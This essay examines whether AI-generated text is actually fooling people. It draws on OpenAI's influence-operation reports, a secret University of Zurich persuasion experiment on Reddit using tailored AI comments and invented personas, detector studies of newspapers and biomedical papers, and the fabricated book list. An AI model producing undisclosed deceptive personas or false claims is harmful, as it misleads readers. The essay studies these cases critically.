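Constantin expected good text generators to make it "incredibly easy and cheap to fool people". For this to happen, someone has to use generated text to deceive, readers have to miss the deception, and the text has to change what they believe or do. Readers usually fail to recognise generated text, but that doesn't mean anyone is trying to fool them with it or succeeding.

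### From forum talk to fake think tanks

Solaiman and colleagues report that after OpenAI announced GPT-2, it looked for misuse on websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, probably because the model was in the news, but there was less of this discussion by mid-May 2019. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and few announced explicit plans. They would have had to supervise GPT-2 closely, because it didn't reliably produce convincing messages.

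This is decent evidence about amateurs, but governments don't usually plan propaganda on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments were harder to observe, and knew that several had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

OpenAI could see more of what propagandists were doing once they started using ChatGPT, because it runs on OpenAI's own systems. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published by OpenAI in 2024, describes campaigns that used its models to write articles and comments on subjects such as the war in Ukraine and the Indian elections. None seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models. OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads, but not how many people believe it.

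Most of the campaigns OpenAI has caught rate a 1 or 2. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two that probably came from China. In one, the operators posed as ordinary Americans and complained on social media that data centres were raising household electricity bills. In the other, they posted cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs. Neither campaign attracted much genuine engagement. The operators also used ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

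OpenAI first reported high-impact campaigns in October 2026, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. It rated a Russian campaign 5 and an Iranian one 4, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

The Russians ran the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank whose leader, Mia Clark, didn't exist. They also released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government issued a denial, so the campaign did change what officials did, but through fake audio rather than text. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the think tank's published material seems to have been original research by local staff who didn't know they were working for Russians.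 The most successful campaign OpenAI described therefore depended less on generated text than Constantin's prediction would suggest.

The Iranian campaign was closer to what she feared. Its operators used AI tools to pitch articles about the war between the United States and Iran, under the names of at least seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets ran almost 100 articles under these names, and their editors evidently didn't notice that the journalists were fake. The stories often drew few comments or reactions, although an article can persuade readers who don't comment on it.

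OpenAI can only catch people who use its own products. In June 2026 it noted that the Chinese strategy for such operations emphasised Chinese models that operators can run locally, so its reports may miss a large part of this activity.

### Was writing ever the expensive part?

In 2019, a LessWrong commenter asked why generated text should be more dangerous than propaganda written by people. The commenter argued that racists already wrote their own histories of the American Civil War, and that the public had learned to mute commercials and check facts. They expected defences against generated text to develop about as fast as the generators.

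The commenter was largely right about cost. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, said in a 2024 story carried by LAist that AI helped propagandists write more and translate better but didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution. People who can generate endless comments still need a credible way to get them to readers.

That problem is much smaller when someone has asked for the text, as editors do with pitches and employers do with applications. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who automatically generated résumés, each with details invented to suit a particular technology job. Easily produced text is useful here because every employer will at least glance at an application.

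People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview also ask for text, by posting an opinion and inviting others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. The researchers posed as people such as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

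In a draft paper, the researchers reported that untailored comments earned deltas 17% of the time. Tailoring replies to the poster's age, gender and politics, which a language model guessed from earlier posts, raised the rate only to 18%. The rate was 9% for a version trained on comments that had previously won deltas, and about 3% for human commenters.

This is the best evidence in the record that undisclosed generated text changed minds, since the posters said it had. But it doesn't show that the model argued several times better than people. Ordinary commenters may put in less effort, and a person willing to invent a traumatic past might also win more deltas. The posters had also asked others to change their minds, which most readers of propaganda haven't done.

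According to the draft, no user raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The forum bars users from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith, so some may have kept their suspicions to themselves. Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Reddit's systems therefore did better than its users at detecting the accounts, but they didn't catch them all.

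The moderators complained that nobody had consented to take part and that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level." The researchers argued that the question was important enough to justify the experiment, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

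### AI text in newspapers and journals

Much AI-written text has nothing to do with propaganda. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classified 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Pangram was especially likely to flag weather reports.

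Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes Pangram. But Jabarian and Imas had tested the detector independently and found that it wrongly flagged about 0.08% of human writing. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 articles it flagged would be mistakes.

Readers would rarely have known that AI was involved, because only seven of the 200 flagged articles that Russell and colleagues checked by hand disclosed it. They also report that 41% of the articles classified as AI-generated contained invented claims.

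Scientific papers show more signs of AI help. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) searched 1.2 million biomedical papers for 379 words that had become suspiciously common since ChatGPT's release, such as "delves" and "potential". They used each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how often it would have appeared without language models.

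Suppose a word appears in a share *q* of abstracts, and the old trend predicts a share *p*. If AI help explains the increase, at least (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*) of all abstracts were written with it. The share is higher if some of those abstracts don't contain the word. In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the trend predicted 33%. Dividing 0.17 by 0.67 gives a minimum of about 25%.

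Counting the papers that contain one particular word gives a low minimum for AI use, because language models don't always use that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted papers containing at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest minimum without too much statistical error. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 had some AI help. These figures are too high if scientists have picked up the words from reading AI text and now use them unaided. They also include papers in which a model only polished one section, so they aren't comparable with the 9% for newspapers.

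Much of this help may be with English. Across 2025, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for those from elsewhere. A researcher in Seoul who has a model tidy up a discussion section isn't trying to deceive anyone, and may well make the paper easier to follow.

Ordinary use can still mislead people. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which didn't exist. The list credited real novelists with invented titles, such as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende and *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir, and gave each a plausible summary. A freelancer had compiled the list with AI and hadn't checked it. King Features, which supplied the supplement, didn't catch the errors, and the *Sun-Times* said its newsroom hadn't reviewed the supplement.

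The list got into print partly because the people responsible for checking it didn't, and it probably helped that it looked like a typical summer reading list. Readers noticed the mistake within days. The summaries didn't contradict themselves, so readers had to know the novelists' work or look up a title to catch it.

### Do readers learn?

Constantin hoped that some people would get better at noticing when they weren't really focusing. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), Milička, Marklová and colleagues tested the related question of whether people can learn to recognise generated text and to judge how well they are doing. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of roughly 100-word passages. In each pair, one passage was the human author's original continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's.

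After each pair, the researchers told one group whether they had chosen correctly. That group got 65.1% right on average and improved as it went on. The others, who learned their results only at the end, got 55.4% right and didn't improve. When people in this group were most confident, they did worse than guessing.

One reason was that they tended to assume a human had written the passage they found easier to read. They also seem to have expected AI text to be stiff and formal. Feedback weakened these assumptions, and people who received it were mostly right when they felt sure.

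This is encouraging for Constantin, because people learned when to trust their own judgement within 17 pairs. But they were judging authorship, which isn't the same as noticing that your attention has drifted. Most participants were young and had degrees, and all the generated text came from one model. Everyday reading also gives very little feedback of this kind, so someone who mistakes a generated article for human writing will usually never find out and may stay overconfident, as one group did.

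Book buyers show what can happen when people suspect AI writing but get no feedback on whether they are right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* covers 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers, collected in early 2026. In about 4.4% of the reviews, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. The figure was 35.1% for books about generative AI, and the next highest category was gardening, at 5.7%. The sample was mostly the critical reviews that Amazon customers had voted most helpful, so these percentages don't measure how common suspicion was among readers in general.

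Some reviewers had good reasons for their accusations. Several people independently reported that a gardening author didn't seem to exist, or that a book contained AI-generated pictures. But of the 36 accusations the study could classify by their evidence, seven included no evidence. Two others were about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote that a book "read like copied from ChatGPT", probably meaning that it was formulaic.

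A false accusation can hurt an honest author, and Milička and colleagues worry about teachers who wrongly accuse students of cheating. Growing suspicion does not prove that readers are getting better at recognizing AI-written text.

Suspicion also had no visible effect on sales. Books that at least one reviewer suspected of being AI-written ranked about as high on Amazon's bestseller lists as books with no such reviews. The book that attracted the most accusations, *The ChatGPT Millionaire*, had an average rating of 4.1 stars. Perhaps most of its buyers didn't notice any AI writing, or didn't mind it because the title mentions ChatGPT.

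### Default to null

When readers don't understand a passage, they usually assume that it is true and that they are missing something, which Constantin calls "default to humility". She advises them to default to null instead and disregard it, because failing to follow a difficult passage feels exactly the same as failing to follow nonsense.

Evidence should change your mind about a claim only if you would be more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. If a page would look equally baffling either way, you learn nothing about the claim from reading it.

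Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, but a reviewer found a serious gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it, and the finished proof appeared in 1995. Hardly anyone outside the field can follow either version. A reader who defaults to humility would accept the faulty argument as readily as the sound one. Readers who default to null would learn nothing from either, but they could still believe the theorem because other mathematicians had checked the final proof.

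The rule can be taken too far, though. Even in 1993, a respected number theorist's claim to have a proof mattered. If you respond as though you had never seen the paper, you lose that information. A better version of the rule would be to ignore the argument you couldn't follow but keep what you know about who made it and who has checked it.

Knowing a text's source now matters more than knowing whether a language model helped write it. Constantin was thinking of a world in which a baffling paragraph might well come from a bot and mean nothing. Today a language model probably helped write any given biomedical paper, but if you can't follow the paper, the most likely reason is still that you lack training in the field.

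The invented reading list is a harder test, because default to null protects readers from GPT-2's nonsense but not from clear writing that is false. Anyone can understand a sentence saying that Andy Weir has written a thriller called *The Last Algorithm*, so neither default applies and the reader has no particular reason to doubt it. Someone who skimmed the list might decide they hadn't taken it in properly and disregard it, while a careful reader would be more likely to go looking for the book.

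Even when a text is nonsense, you have to notice that you haven't understood it, and people who are skimming or who fall for the Moses illusion often don't. The rule may also be hard to follow once you notice. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, so it isn't easy to go back to the state you were in before you read something.

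Checking something outside the text helps more when the text is clear but false. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* alleged that a site called *The Wire by Acutus* was AI-generated. The investigation started with an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who would conduct an interview only in writing. A search turned up nobody of that name publicly connected with the site. The Amazon customers had done much the same when they looked for a gardening author and found no trace of one.
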